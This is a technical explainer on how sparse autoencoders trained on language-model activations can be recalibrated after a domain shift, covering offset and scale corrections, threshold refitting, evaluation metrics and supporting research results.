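# Recalibrating the biases, thresholds and input scale of a sparse autoencoder after a domain shift

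## How a sparse autoencoder decides what fires, and what a new domain changes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, each activation has 2,304 entries. A single entry seldom means much on its own. Researchers work on the assumption that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, and that a model uses far more directions than an activation has entries. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

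A sparse autoencoder is a second, much smaller network that researchers train to undo this packing. Its hidden layer has thousands of units, called latents. On any one token, typically only a few dozen latents fire, meaning their values are not zero, and the autoencoder rebuilds the activation from those values. If training goes well, many latents correspond to something a person can name.

Training fits the autoencoder to activations from one domain, the source domain. People then apply it to another, the target domain, such as medical notes instead of web pages, or the chat version of a model instead of the base version. If the new activations have a different average, size or mixture, latents can fire on tokens that lack their concept and stay at zero on tokens that have it. Recalibration is the repair that takes the least compute. It freezes the two large weight matrices and refits only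 the biases, the thresholds (or the number of latents allowed to fire) and the input scale.

### From activation to latent

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write the autoencoder in a common form:

z = W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc

f = σ(z)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation of one token. The first step subtracts the decoder bias b_dec, which serves as a centre point. The encoder matrix W_enc has one row per latent, and the dot product of that row with the centred activation measures how far the activation points in the direction that the latent detects. Adding the latent's encoder bias, its entry in b_enc, gives the pre-activation z. The rule σ then sets most pre-activations to zero, and f holds the resulting values. The decoder matrix W_dec has one column per latent. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the firing latents' columns, each weighted by its latent's value in f, plus the decoder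 bias.

Designs differ mainly in σ. The oldest rule, ReLU, keeps every positive pre-activation and zeroes the rest, so the encoder bias affects both whether a latent fires and how strongly. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) shows why this is a problem with a toy latent whose pre-activation is high when its concept is present and low, but not always below zero, when the concept is absent. ReLU lets the low positive values through as false positives. Lowering the bias removes them, but it also reduces every correct activation by the same amount, so the reconstruction is too weak. The paper's solution, JumpReLU, gives each latent a threshold θ, zeroing values below it and leaving values above it unchanged. Moving the threshold therefore changes whether a latent fires, but not how strongly.

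TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token, regardless of their absolute levels. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead keep the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens, so that k becomes the average number kept per token. In one of their autoencoders, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, they replace the batch rule with one threshold for all latents, so that a token's result does not depend on the other tokens in its batch. They estimate this threshold from the smallest values kept in several batches.

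Fixed thresholds and TopK fail differently after a domain shift. With fixed thresholds, a general rise in pre-activations makes more latents fire. With TopK, exactly k latents still fire and the shift only changes which ones, so the number of active latents can't be used to detect the failure.

The input scale comes in before all of this. For *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) divided raw activations by a constant C, chosen so that their mean squared length was one. After training they folded both the division and the subtraction of b_dec into the other constants:

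b_enc′ = C·b_enc − C·W_enc b_dec

b_dec′ = C·b_dec

θ′ = C·θ

Folding leaves the reconstructions identical but affects recalibration, because changing b_dec′ now moves only the reconstruction and no longer recentres the input. To recentre the input by a vector δ as well, one must subtract W_enc δ from the encoder bias. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses the same folding for the Gemma 3 models. Other designs keep the normalisation outside the network. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), for example, standardises its autoencoders' inputs to zero mean and unit variance, using statistics from 50,000 activations.

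### Three kinds of shift

If a domain shift adds the same vector δ to every activation, the pre-activation of a latent with encoder row w changes by w·δ, which differs between latents but is the same on every token. If the shift instead multiplies every activation by a factor s, the part of the pre-activation that comes from the input is also multiplied by s. The biases and thresholds don't change, so latents close to their thresholds start or stop firing. Recalibration can cancel both changes exactly. Real shifts are more complicated, and which statistics they change depends on their cause.

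A new domain changes how often each kind of activation occurs. The mean, the average length and the correlations between entries can all move, but only because of this change in the mixture, since the model's weights are the same and any given passage still yields the same activations. Firing rates also move, often rightly, since a latent for French ought to fire more on French. Lieberum and colleagues compared subsets of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and found that their autoencoders did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual corpus. They conjecture that the Europarl result is weak because the training data was mostly English. Document length also affects the mixture. In their autoencoders, reconstruction error starts near zero and climbs steeply over the first few tokens of a sequence, so average error will differ between short prompts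 and long documents, even on the same subject.

A chat template also wraps each message in fixed marker tokens that show who is speaking, and some of these have activations far longer than those of ordinary words. For this reason, Lieberum and colleagues excluded the tokens that open the user's turn when they trained autoencoders for a chat model. An activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so the positions before the user's prompt are identical across all prompts, as Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. The template therefore adds the same few extreme points to every conversation, and these can badly distort an estimate of scale. If one token in a hundred is 50 times as long as the rest, the root-mean-square length rises about fivefold although the other 99 have not changed,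 and a scale refitted to that figure would shrink ordinary tokens to a fifth of their proper size.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower dataset, changes the model's weights, so the same text produces different activations. Their mean, scale and directions can all change. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained copies of Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks and compared activations on the same text before and after. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, never fell below 0.96. But when Chopra ran the same activations through a frozen autoencoder, the similarity of the latents dropped as low as 0.557, in a late layer after training on 2,000 examples of a language-inference task.

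Two activations can have a high cosine similarity and still make different features fire. Vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 differ by 28 percent of that length, and near a threshold even a small difference can determine whether a feature fires. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so it cannot detect a change of scale. Neither can the "activation shift" that Blasi Núñez and colleagues define for fine-tuned models. They rescale the original and fine-tuned activations to a fixed length, then divide the squared distance between them by the usual spread across neutral prompts. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means a change as large as that spread. Neither measure distinguishes an offset shared by all tokens, which a bias could correct, from one that varies by token.

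The causes often occur together. For example, a hospital that runs a chat model on patient messages has new text, a template and changed weights.

### Measuring the damage

L0 is the average number of latents that fire per token. A latent's firing rate is the share of tokens on which it fires, so L0 is the sum of all the firing rates. With 16,384 latents and an L0 of 50, the average rate is 0.3 percent. Because L0 is a sum, it can stay the same on a new domain even if half the latents fire more often and the other half fire less often.

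The fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, measures reconstruction:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

The score is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one no better than always predicting the mean x̄. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, use the mean of the training activations. On a new domain, the mean of the target activations gives a stricter score. Using the training mean there adds the squared distance between the two means to the denominator, which lowers the score and makes the autoencoder look better the further the mean has moved.

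Delisle and Tan worry about a few tokens with enormous activations, which put most of the variance along one direction. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B left 0.04 percent of the total variance unexplained, but 33 percent of the variance outside that direction. Excluding the first position of each sequence cut the direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen the share stayed at 99.7 percent. A target domain with more such tokens can therefore have a lower fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) than the source, even if the autoencoder reconstructs ordinary words worse. Lieberum and colleagues mask padding and the start and end tokens before they compute their metrics, and a comparison between domains needs to make the same exclusions in both.

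CE loss recovered asks what the reconstruction does to the language model. Cross-entropy (CE) loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token. Researchers measure it with the model intact, with x̂ in place of x, and with zeros in place of x. The formula in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) is:

CE loss recovered = 1 − (CE_reconstructed − CE_intact) / (CE_zeroed − CE_intact)

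*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, uses the same ratio in rearranged form. A high score can hide a substantial rise in loss, because the ratio's baseline is the loss with the layer zeroed, and zeroing an important layer ruins the predictions. If the loss is 3.0 with the model intact, 10.0 with the layer zeroed and 3.35 with the reconstruction, the score is 95 percent, yet the model's predictions are as uncertain as if it had 42 percent more tokens to choose between. Lieberum and colleagues report the rise in loss itself, which can mislead on chat data. On users' messages, splicing in the base model's autoencoder sometimes *lowered* the loss. They attribute this to chat training, which does not teach a model to predict what users write. It is safer to measure the loss on the model's own replies.

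All these figures are averages, but recalibration adjusts each latent separately. Whether a latent counts as dead, meaning that it never fires, depends on how many tokens are checked. Rajamanoharan and colleagues count a latent as dead if it fires on fewer than one token in 10 million, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) typically does so if it has not fired for 10 million tokens during training. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on synthetic data, latents that looked dead still fired occasionally, but too rarely to be detected in the window used. Samples from the target domain are often small. If a latent does not fire in a million tokens, this shows only that its rate is below about three in a million, at the usual 95 percent confidence, and the evidence is weaker if the tokens come from a few long documents.

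Dense latents are usually defined as those that fire on more than 10 percent of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that less than 0.06 percent of latents were dense in autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, or fewer than 80 per autoencoder. McDougall and colleagues eliminated dense latents by penalizing high firing rates during training.

A latent misfires when it fires on tokens that lack its concept or fails to fire on tokens that have it. Finding misfires requires labels for which tokens carry the concept, so counting how often a latent fires is not enough. Some misses also have causes other than a domain shift. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for words that start with S that might fire on 95 percent of them and miss an arbitrary 5 percent, because more specific latents fire on those instead. Such misses already occur on the source domain, so a fair test of recalibration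 has to compare misfires before and after the domain shift.

### Why recalibration is cheap

*Gemma Scope* includes an autoencoder with 16,384 latents for every layer of Gemma 2 2B. Each autoencoder has two matrices of 2,304 × 16,384 numbers, about 75.5 million together. It also has 16,384 encoder biases, 16,384 thresholds, 2,304 decoder bias entries and one input scale. These total 35,073 numbers, or about 0.05 percent of the matrices' total. A BatchTopK autoencoder of the same size has a single threshold, so its biases, threshold and input scale total 18,690 numbers.

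Recalibration also needs less data than training. Lieberum and colleagues trained each autoencoder of this width on 4 billion tokens. A latent with a firing rate of 0.3 percent fires about 3,000 times in a million tokens, which is enough to estimate its rate to within a few percent if the tokens are reasonably varied. Rare latents need a far larger sample, and recalibration still requires running the language model over the target text to collect the activations. Adjusting all 35,073 parameters also cannot change the direction of any encoder or decoder vector.

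There are three views on what to do when an autoencoder is applied to a new domain. One is to recalibrate it, because the directions are still right and only the mean, scale or cutoffs no longer fit. Another is to leave it unchanged, because it often transfers well enough and a new firing rate may reflect a real property of the new domain that refitting would erase. The third is to retrain the weights, because changing biases or thresholds cannot add a direction that the dictionary lacks. McDougall and colleagues retrained in this way when they fine-tuned base-model autoencoders on chat responses.

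## The case for recalibration: correcting the mean and scale of the input

Recalibration can fully undo a shift that multiplies every activation by one positive number and adds one fixed vector. The strongest case for recalibration is that, even when real shifts are more complex, changes in offset and scale cause much of the damage, and correcting them takes so little effort that it should come before any retraining.

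### The exact correction

Write a target activation as x′ = αx + δ, where x is the corresponding source activation, α is the scale and δ is the offset. Three changes restore the autoencoder's behaviour:

b_dec′ = αb_dec + δ

b_enc′ = αb_enc

θ′ = αθ

To see why, put the new values into the formula for the pre-activation:

z′ = W_enc(αx + δ − αb_dec − δ) + αb_enc = αz

The offset cancels, and every pre-activation is α times its old value. The thresholds are scaled by the same factor, so z′ exceeds θ′ exactly when z exceeded θ, and the same latents fire on the same tokens. Their values are also scaled by α, so the reconstruction is αx̂ + δ and the error is α(x − x̂). Squared error and variance are both scaled by α², so the fraction of variance unexplained stays the same, provided the variance is computed around the target mean.

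The same rule applies to the other designs. A ReLU autoencoder's threshold is zero, so scaling doesn't change it. In a TopK autoencoder, multiplying every pre-activation by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so k stays the same. A BatchTopK autoencoder has one threshold to multiply.

For folded constants like those of *Gemma Scope*, the rules for the decoder bias and thresholds stay the same, but the encoder bias becomes

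b_enc′ = αb_enc − W_enc δ

The extra term is one dot product per latent. Without it, latents that point along the offset fire too much and reconstruct part of what the decoder bias already adds.

Biases and thresholds can't correct for much more than this. Suppose a shift multiplies activations by a matrix A instead of a single number. A latent with encoder row w now computes w·(Ax) instead of w·x. A new bias only adds a constant and a new threshold only moves a cutoff, so they can restore the old firing pattern only if w·(Ax) is a fixed multiple of w·x for every x. One latent might meet this condition by chance, but a dictionary with more latents than dimensions, pointing in generally different directions, meets it only if A is a single number times the identity matrix.

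For example, suppose activations have two entries and a latent has encoder row (1, 1). The tokens (3, 0) and (0, 3) both have a pre-activation of 3. If the new domain doubles only the first entry, their pre-activations become 6 and 3, and no change to the bias or threshold can make them equal again. If the new domain instead rotates activations by a quarter turn, a token (s, s) becomes (−s, s). Its pre-activation is then zero for every s, so the latent's output no longer contains information about s.

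We can undo A by applying its inverse before the encoder and A after the decoder. This changes the weights, replacing W_enc with W_enc A⁻¹ and W_dec with A W_dec. If A scales each dimension separately, the change would take only 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B, which makes it a lightweight intermediate step between recalibration and retraining.

### How an offset changes firing rates

Most latents fire rarely, so their thresholds lie far out in the tail of their pre-activations, where small movements have large effects. Suppose a latent's pre-activations follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its threshold is 3. The latent fires on 0.13 percent of tokens. Shifting or scaling the pre-activations without moving the threshold gives these rates:

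| Change in pre-activation | Firing rate | Firings per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13% | 1,350 |
| Offset of +1.5 | 6.7% | 66,800 |
| Offset of −1.5 | 0.0003% | 3 |
| Offset of +0.1 | 0.19% | 1,870 |
| Multiplied by 1.5 | 2.3% | 22,800 |
| Multiplied by 0.75 | 0.003% | 32 |

An offset of +1.5 brings the latent close to the usual cutoff for a dense latent, and an offset of −1.5 makes it almost dead. If half the latents in a dictionary receive +1.5 and half receive −1.5, the average offset is zero, but L0 rises about 25-fold because the first half gain far more firings than the second half can lose.

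The bell curve exaggerates some of this. For a good latent, the tokens that carry its concept form a separate cluster, often well above the threshold. If that cluster lies around 6, an offset of −1.5 moves it to 4.5 and the latent still fires on nearly all of those tokens. An offset of +1.5 adds false firings with or without such a cluster, because it raises the values of the many unrelated tokens.

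### What an uncorrected mean does during training

The most thorough evidence that a constant offset can disable latents comes from training new autoencoders. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) investigated why the same training recipe left almost no dead latents on GPT-2, an early language model, but 72 percent dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. They traced the difference to activation dimensions whose values are large and nearly the same on every token.

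In their example, one dimension stays near 1,000 whatever the input, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A latent whose encoder weight on that dimension is +0.01 gains 10 on every token and always fires. A latent with a weight of −0.01 loses 10 and never does. In general, with μ as the mean activation and the biases at zero, a pre-activation splits into two parts:

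w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

Simon and colleagues call the first part, which is the same for every token in the domain, the shift. The second part, the signal, depends on the token's content. Which part dominates depends on the ratio γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where ‖μ‖ is the length of the mean and ‖σ‖ is the overall spread of the activations around it.

From this ratio they derive how many latents are dead before training begins. Each encoder row starts as a random direction, so in d dimensions the shifts of different latents follow a bell curve with standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d. The signal has a typical size of ‖σ‖/√d. Over N tokens, the largest signal reaches about C standard deviations, where C is 4.26 for 100,000 tokens. A latent whose shift lies further below zero than that can never fire. The share of such latents is

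P(dead by ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a. The number of dimensions cancels out, so the formula applies to models of any width.

TopK autoencoders set a higher bar, because a latent must also rank among the top k of n latents on at least one token. If γ is large, nearly the same k latents win every time, and

P(dead by TopK) ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ)

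where t_k is the level that only a fraction k/n of a standard normal distribution exceeds. With k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42. For γ = 15 the formulas give 39 percent dead by ReLU and 98 percent dead by TopK. AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15, and about 98 percent of its latents were dead at the start.

Simon and colleagues compared γ with the number of dead latents across 454 combinations of model and layer, from language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two quantities always rise together, was 0.82 for ReLU deaths and 0.89 for TopK deaths. They had to rescale every token to the same length before measuring γ. Without that step, the correlation on one vision model, DINOv3-7B, was −0.61, because its layers with the worst constant dimensions also had the most uneven token lengths. The formula also predicts too many deaths where a few tokens have unusually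 strong signals, because those signals activate latents that would otherwise stay silent.

The bias can learn the mean during training and revive dead latents, but it learns slowly. In experiments on synthetic activations, the bias reached about 99 percent of the mean within 200,000 steps when γ was 5 or less. When γ was near 20, it reached only about 90 percent after 2 million steps. When γ was 30 or more, it reached 50 to 70 percent, and 75 to 90 percent of latents remained dead. The bias learns slowly because the weights adapt to a large mean first, and once the live latents reconstruct the mean, little error remains to move the bias. The weights adapt first because the effect of a small change to an encoder weight is proportional to the size of the input, while the effect of a change to a bias is not.

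In one control experiment at γ = 20, they froze all the weights and trained only the bias. The bias reached about 99 percent of the mean within 120,000 steps, compared with 87 percent after a million steps of ordinary training. Recalibration also freezes the weights, so they can't learn to account for the mean in place of the bias. It doesn't need gradient steps, since averaging a sample of activations gives the mean directly.

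Setting the autoencoder's bias to the centre of the activations before training removed nearly all dead latents. On ESM3, a protein language model, the share of latents dead at the start fell from 83 percent to near zero, and on AlphaFold3 it fell from 98 percent to under 5 percent. In a middle layer of ESM3, about 75 percent of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training. An auxiliary loss that trains dead latents on the remaining error reduced this to about 25 percent, and centring kept it near zero. Centring also made the surviving latents more useful, as a centred autoencoder with 2,048 latents matched 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred one with 8,192.

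Centring changed little on GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models whose γ is low, which limits how far the result applies to language models. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, reports a larger effect. Norton measured the same ratio at 0.904 in one layer of GPT-2, and subtracting the mean cut the share of dead latents from 40.7 to 0.5 percent. But Norton got this result at one learning rate, and many of the deaths in the experiments happened during training, which a frozen autoencoder doesn't undergo.

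Centring helped only partly in Evo1, a model of DNA. It reduced dead latents from 96 to 73 percent at the start of training, and about 58 percent were still dead at the end. In Evo1, four of 4,096 principal components (the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most) hold 99 percent of the variance. TopK selects the latents aligned with those four directions on every token. Giving each entry of the activation the same variance reduced the initial share of dead latents from 73 to 49 percent. Whitening, which rotates the activations and gives every direction the same variance, reduced it to zero. Both methods require more than an offset and a single scale, and adjusting biases and thresholds can't reproduce the matrix that whitening requires.

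### From new autoencoders to trained ones

Simon and colleagues trained all their autoencoders from scratch, so applying their result to an already trained autoencoder on a new domain is an inference. Only part of the result carries over.

The split into a constant part and a signal still holds, because it is algebra. A trained autoencoder has adapted to the source mean through its biases and weights, so the change in the mean is what disturbs it. The relevant ratio is therefore ‖δ‖/‖σ‖, the size of that change relative to the total spread of the activations. For a random encoder row, this ratio is the typical size of the offset in that latent's pre-activations, measured in standard deviations. An offset of 1.5, as in the example above, would require the mean to move by 1.5 times the total spread. A move of a tenth of the spread would typically shift a latent by 0.1 standard deviations, which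 changes its firing rate by about a third.

The death-rate formulas assume random encoder rows, so they do not apply to a trained encoder. Trained rows point along directions that the data uses, and a new domain is likely to move the mean along some of those directions. A few latents could then receive very large offsets while most receive almost none. A total for the whole dictionary would not show this, so it is better to compute W_enc δ, which gives the offset of each latent.

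The problem is in one respect worse after training, because the autoencoder's parameters are no longer being updated. When Simon and colleagues froze the bias during training, latents with permanently negative pre-activations stayed dead until the end of the run, even though all the weights were still being updated. In a deployed autoencoder, a latent that the offset has silenced will stay silent until someone changes its bias or threshold.

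### Does fine-tuning add an offset?

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning a language model can move its activations by nearly the same vector on every token. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, which trains small additions to chosen weight matrices. In one set of runs, they trained an addition to a single layer and recorded the vector it added on each of 40 tokens. Half of the tokens came from the training data and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair of these vectors lay along nearly the same line.

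Wang and colleagues compared the vectors' directions while ignoring sign, and they describe the addition as conditional, meaning that its strength can depend on the token. The vectors may therefore differ in length or sign, in which case δ would not describe the change completely. Replacing the conditional addition with one constant vector worked about as well in early layers on a task about numerical functions, though less consistently. A constant vector therefore captures much of the change on these narrow tasks, but not all of it.

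*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) reports offsets of this kind in 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers averaged the difference in activations before and after fine-tuning over 10,000 samples of pretraining text, at each of the first five token positions. Adding this average difference to a model's activations made the model write text that resembled its fine-tuning data, even when the prompt was unrelated. Mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning set removed most of the offset, so broad chat training may leave a much weaker one. The offset also carries information about the training, so removing it from the input could hide a real difference between the models.

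*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) gives similar evidence from image generators. It compares fixed vectors with LoRA additions of the same size as ways to imitate a model's further training by reinforcement learning. The LoRA additions can vary with the input, but they showed no detectable advantage. For reasoning in language models, *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports a remaining gap between training fixed vectors and training the full model, and suggests that using the same vector at every token partly explains it. Both experiments measure task performance rather than how far the activations moved or which latents misfired, so they support the idea of a common offset only indirectly.

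### Estimating the offset and the scale

Recalibration needs a sample of activations from each domain, but it doesn't need pairs of matching texts. If x′ = αx + δ, the means satisfy μ′ = αμ + δ. The spread s, which is the root-mean-square distance from the mean, satisfies s′ = αs. So

α = s′/s

δ = μ′ − αμ

If the two domains are two versions of one model, the same text can go through both. Ordinary least squares then fits α and δ to the matched activations, and the remaining error is the part of the change that an offset and a scale cannot explain.

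With these estimates, the rule for the decoder bias becomes b_dec′ = μ′ + α(b_dec − μ). The bias keeps its old displacement from the mean, multiplied by α. Setting the bias to the new mean, as Simon and colleagues do before training, would discard this displacement, which a trained autoencoder may rely on. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes such a case in preliminary notes. In some of Anthropic's autoencoders, subtracting the decoder bias gave a constant nonzero input on neurons that were almost inactive throughout the dataset. The encoder's weights on those neurons turned this constant into a hidden negative bias. Resetting the decoder bias to the mean would remove most of the constant, and latents that depended on it would fire more often.

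The choice of centre matters when a few tokens have very large activations. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. The distances aren't squared, so a few extreme tokens can hardly move it. On 15 of the 19 models that Simon and colleagues checked, it nearly matched the mean. On the other four, extreme tokens made the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the median. In one layer of DINOv3-B, a vision model, 57.6 percent of latents were dead at the start without centring, 91.7 percent with the mean and none with the geometric median. The formulas for α and δ also work with the median, provided both domains use it. The measure of spread should then be robust too, such as the median distance from the centre.

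Simon and colleagues estimated the geometric median from only 500 tokens. The ordinary mean of n independent tokens has an error of about s/√n, where s is the spread. With 500 tokens, the error is about 4.5 percent of the spread, enough to change the example latent's firing rate by about 15 percent. With 10,000 tokens, the firing rate would change by about 3 percent. Tokens from the same document resemble each other, so a real sample needs to be larger for the same accuracy.

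Even a large sample can give a poor estimate of the input's mean and scale if it isn't representative. Norton trained networks to play Atari games and measured the ratio of mean to spread in the input to one layer. In Breakout, the same untrained encoders gave a ratio of about 3 on a mixture of random and expert play, but 13 to 18 on random play alone. Similarly, for a language model, a sample of short questions could give a poor estimate for long conversations.

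### Refitting the decoder bias and folding in the scale

The decoder bias also has a direct solution if the latents' values are held fixed. The bias that minimises the squared reconstruction error is the average of what the latents leave unexplained:

b_dec′ = average of (x′ − W_dec f)

Changing the decoder bias from b_dec to this value lowers the mean squared error by the squared length of the average residual under the old bias. The new bias equals αb_dec + δ if the shift is exactly a scaling by α plus an offset δ, the encoder's constants are already correct, and b_dec was optimal on the source domain.

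The order of the steps matters. In an autoencoder that subtracts the decoder bias, b_dec, from its input, refitting b_dec also changes which latents fire, so the new bias was fitted to latent values that no longer hold. Folding this subtraction into the encoder bias first avoids the problem. One can then correct the encoder biases and thresholds, compute the latents' values on the target sample, and refit the decoder bias last.

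The folded decoder bias affects only the reconstruction, so a lower fraction of variance unexplained after refitting it is not evidence that the latents again detect the right things.

If an autoencoder still divides its raw input by a constant C, changing C is enough to correct the scale. The full correction replaces C with αC, adds δ/(αC) to the decoder bias, with δ measured in raw units, and leaves the encoder biases and thresholds unchanged. Folding the new constants into the parameters, as Lieberum and colleagues did with theirs for *Gemma Scope*, gives the same result as directly correcting parameters that already have the old constants folded in. Users of a published autoencoder can apply the correction without knowing the original C, since only the ratio α matters. They need to estimate α separately for each layer and each place in the layer, because typical activation lengths can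 differ between them by several orders of magnitude.

Another option is to choose the scales by minimising a loss. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) describes a procedure that freezes a trained autoencoder's encoder and decoder, then fits an input scale, an output scale and a new activation function together on a calibration batch. This shows that such a fit is practical, but the paper uses it to convert existing autoencoders to the new activation function and does not test it on a domain shift.

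### A direct test of rescaling

Subtracting the mean before refitting the input scale prevents a shift in the mean from being mistaken for a change in scale. The average length of the activations, which sets the scale in training, depends on both the mean and the spread, since the mean squared length equals ‖μ‖² + s². Suppose the source activations have a mean of length 3 and a spread of 4, so that their root-mean-square length is 5. If the mean grows to a length of 9.2 in the target domain while the spread stays at 4, the root-mean-square length rises to about 10. A scale based on length would then halve every activation, including the part that varies between tokens, although the true α is 1.

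Lieberum and colleagues tested the scale correction on its own. They applied autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to responses from the chat version, with and without rescaling the chat activations to the base model's average length. Rescaling lowered L0, so the chat activations must have been longer on average. At a given L0, rescaling made the fraction of variance unexplained very slightly worse.

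This result suggests that a wrong scale did not cause much of the damage in that case. If the chat activations had been exact multiples of the base activations, rescaling would have made the autoencoders perform as well as they did on the base model. Lieberum and colleagues connect the result with earlier findings that autoencoders adapt surprisingly well to different values of L0. Rescaling seems mostly to have traded some accuracy for fewer active latents, at close to the usual rate.

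Lieberum and colleagues matched the average length of the activations without recentring them, so their experiment did not test the offset. If chat training had moved the mean, the ratio of lengths would have been the wrong estimate of α, and the offset would have stayed in the input. They also measured reconstruction across the whole dictionary, but reconstruction can stay almost constant while individual latents gain or lose most of their firings. A fuller test would correct the mean and spread together, then check on labelled tokens whether each latent fires where it did before the shift.

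## The case for recalibration: refitting thresholds and the number of active latents

Correcting the mean and scale fixes only the part of a shift that is the same for every token. Some latents may still fire too often or too rarely, which leaves the encoder biases, the thresholds and the number of active latents, k, to adjust. Several procedures exist for fitting these, most of them developed for training an autoencoder or for running it on one token at a time. No published experiment appears to apply any of these procedures alone, with the weights frozen, to a shifted domain. The case for refitting therefore rests on derivation and on results from source domains.

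### Moving a threshold or moving a bias

Raising a JumpReLU latent's threshold by 2 makes it fire on the same inputs as lowering its encoder bias by 2, but lowering the bias also reduces each nonzero activation by 2.

Suppose the toy latent of Rajamanoharan and colleagues has a pre-activation of 6 on tokens with its concept and up to 2 on unrelated tokens. Lowering the bias by 2 silences the latent on the unrelated tokens, but also reduces its activation on the concept's tokens from 6 to 4. If the decoder direction has length one, this reduction adds 4 to the squared error each time the latent fires correctly. A threshold of 2 silences the latent on the unrelated tokens without adding this error.

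When a domain shift adds a constant to a latent's pre-activations, changing the bias works better than changing the threshold. Suppose the shift adds 2, so that pre-activations rise from 6 to 8 on the concept's tokens and from 0 to 2 on unrelated tokens. If we raise the threshold, the latent fires on the same tokens as before, but each activation is 2 too high. Lowering the bias by 2 corrects both the firings and their strength. Raising the threshold is better when pre-activations have spread upwards on unrelated tokens but stayed the same on the concept's tokens.

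The median pre-activation helps tell these cases apart. Most latents are inactive on nearly all tokens, so tokens without the concept determine the median, and it hardly moves if the concept becomes more or less common. Once the scale is correct, the change in a latent's median between the two domains estimates its offset, and subtracting that change from the encoder bias removes the offset. The estimate fails if the mixture of other concepts has changed enough to move the median.

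ReLU autoencoders have no threshold to adjust. Adding a threshold to each latent turns the autoencoder into a JumpReLU design, with one extra parameter per latent.

### One threshold for all latents

The number of active latents (L0) can drift when an autoencoder stays fixed while its inputs change. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, for five generations on text generated by its own previous version, and trained a control on real text. With the original autoencoders frozen, the gap in L0 between the two models grew over the generations for every autoencoder width and design tested. The researchers then continued training the autoencoders, including their weights, so the experiment does not show how much refitting the thresholds alone would have recovered.

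The simplest way to restore L0 is to refit one threshold for the whole dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues define the threshold for a BatchTopK autoencoder as

θ = average over batches of min{f_ij : f_ij > 0}

where f_ij is the value of latent j on token i after the batch rule has zeroed everything outside the largest n × k values. To refit the threshold, one repeats this calculation on batches of target tokens with the weights frozen.

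In the experiments on Gemma 2 2B, each batch had 4,096 tokens and the autoencoder had 16,384 latents. With k = 32, the rule keeps 131,072 of about 67 million values, so only about 0.2 percent of values exceed the threshold.

Each batch should mix tokens from many documents. If every batch comes from one document, the cutoff varies widely between batches, and the average cutoff may not give an average of k firings. This is easy to check by measuring L0 on fresh target tokens. Raising the threshold never increases L0, so one can also search directly for the threshold that gives the desired L0. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, fit their threshold so that the average L0 stays at k.

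A single threshold can restore L0 while leaving most of the damage in place. In the bell-curve example with a threshold of 3, half of the latents gain 1.5 and half lose 1.5. Raising the common threshold to about 4.28 brings L0 back to its old value. The latents that gained 1.5 then fire on 0.27 percent of tokens, twice their old rate. Those that lost 1.5 fire about four times in a billion tokens, so half of the dictionary is dead. A common threshold works well when the shift has affected all latents in roughly the same way, as a change of scale does, so the offsets need correcting first.

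### One threshold per latent

A finer method sets each latent's threshold separately to produce a chosen firing rate. If latent i should fire on a share r_i of tokens, its threshold is the value that a share r_i of its target pre-activations exceed. For a rate of 0.3 percent on a million tokens, the threshold goes just below the latent's 3,000th largest pre-activation. In ReLU designs, shifting the encoder bias until that pre-activation lies just above zero gives the same firing rate.

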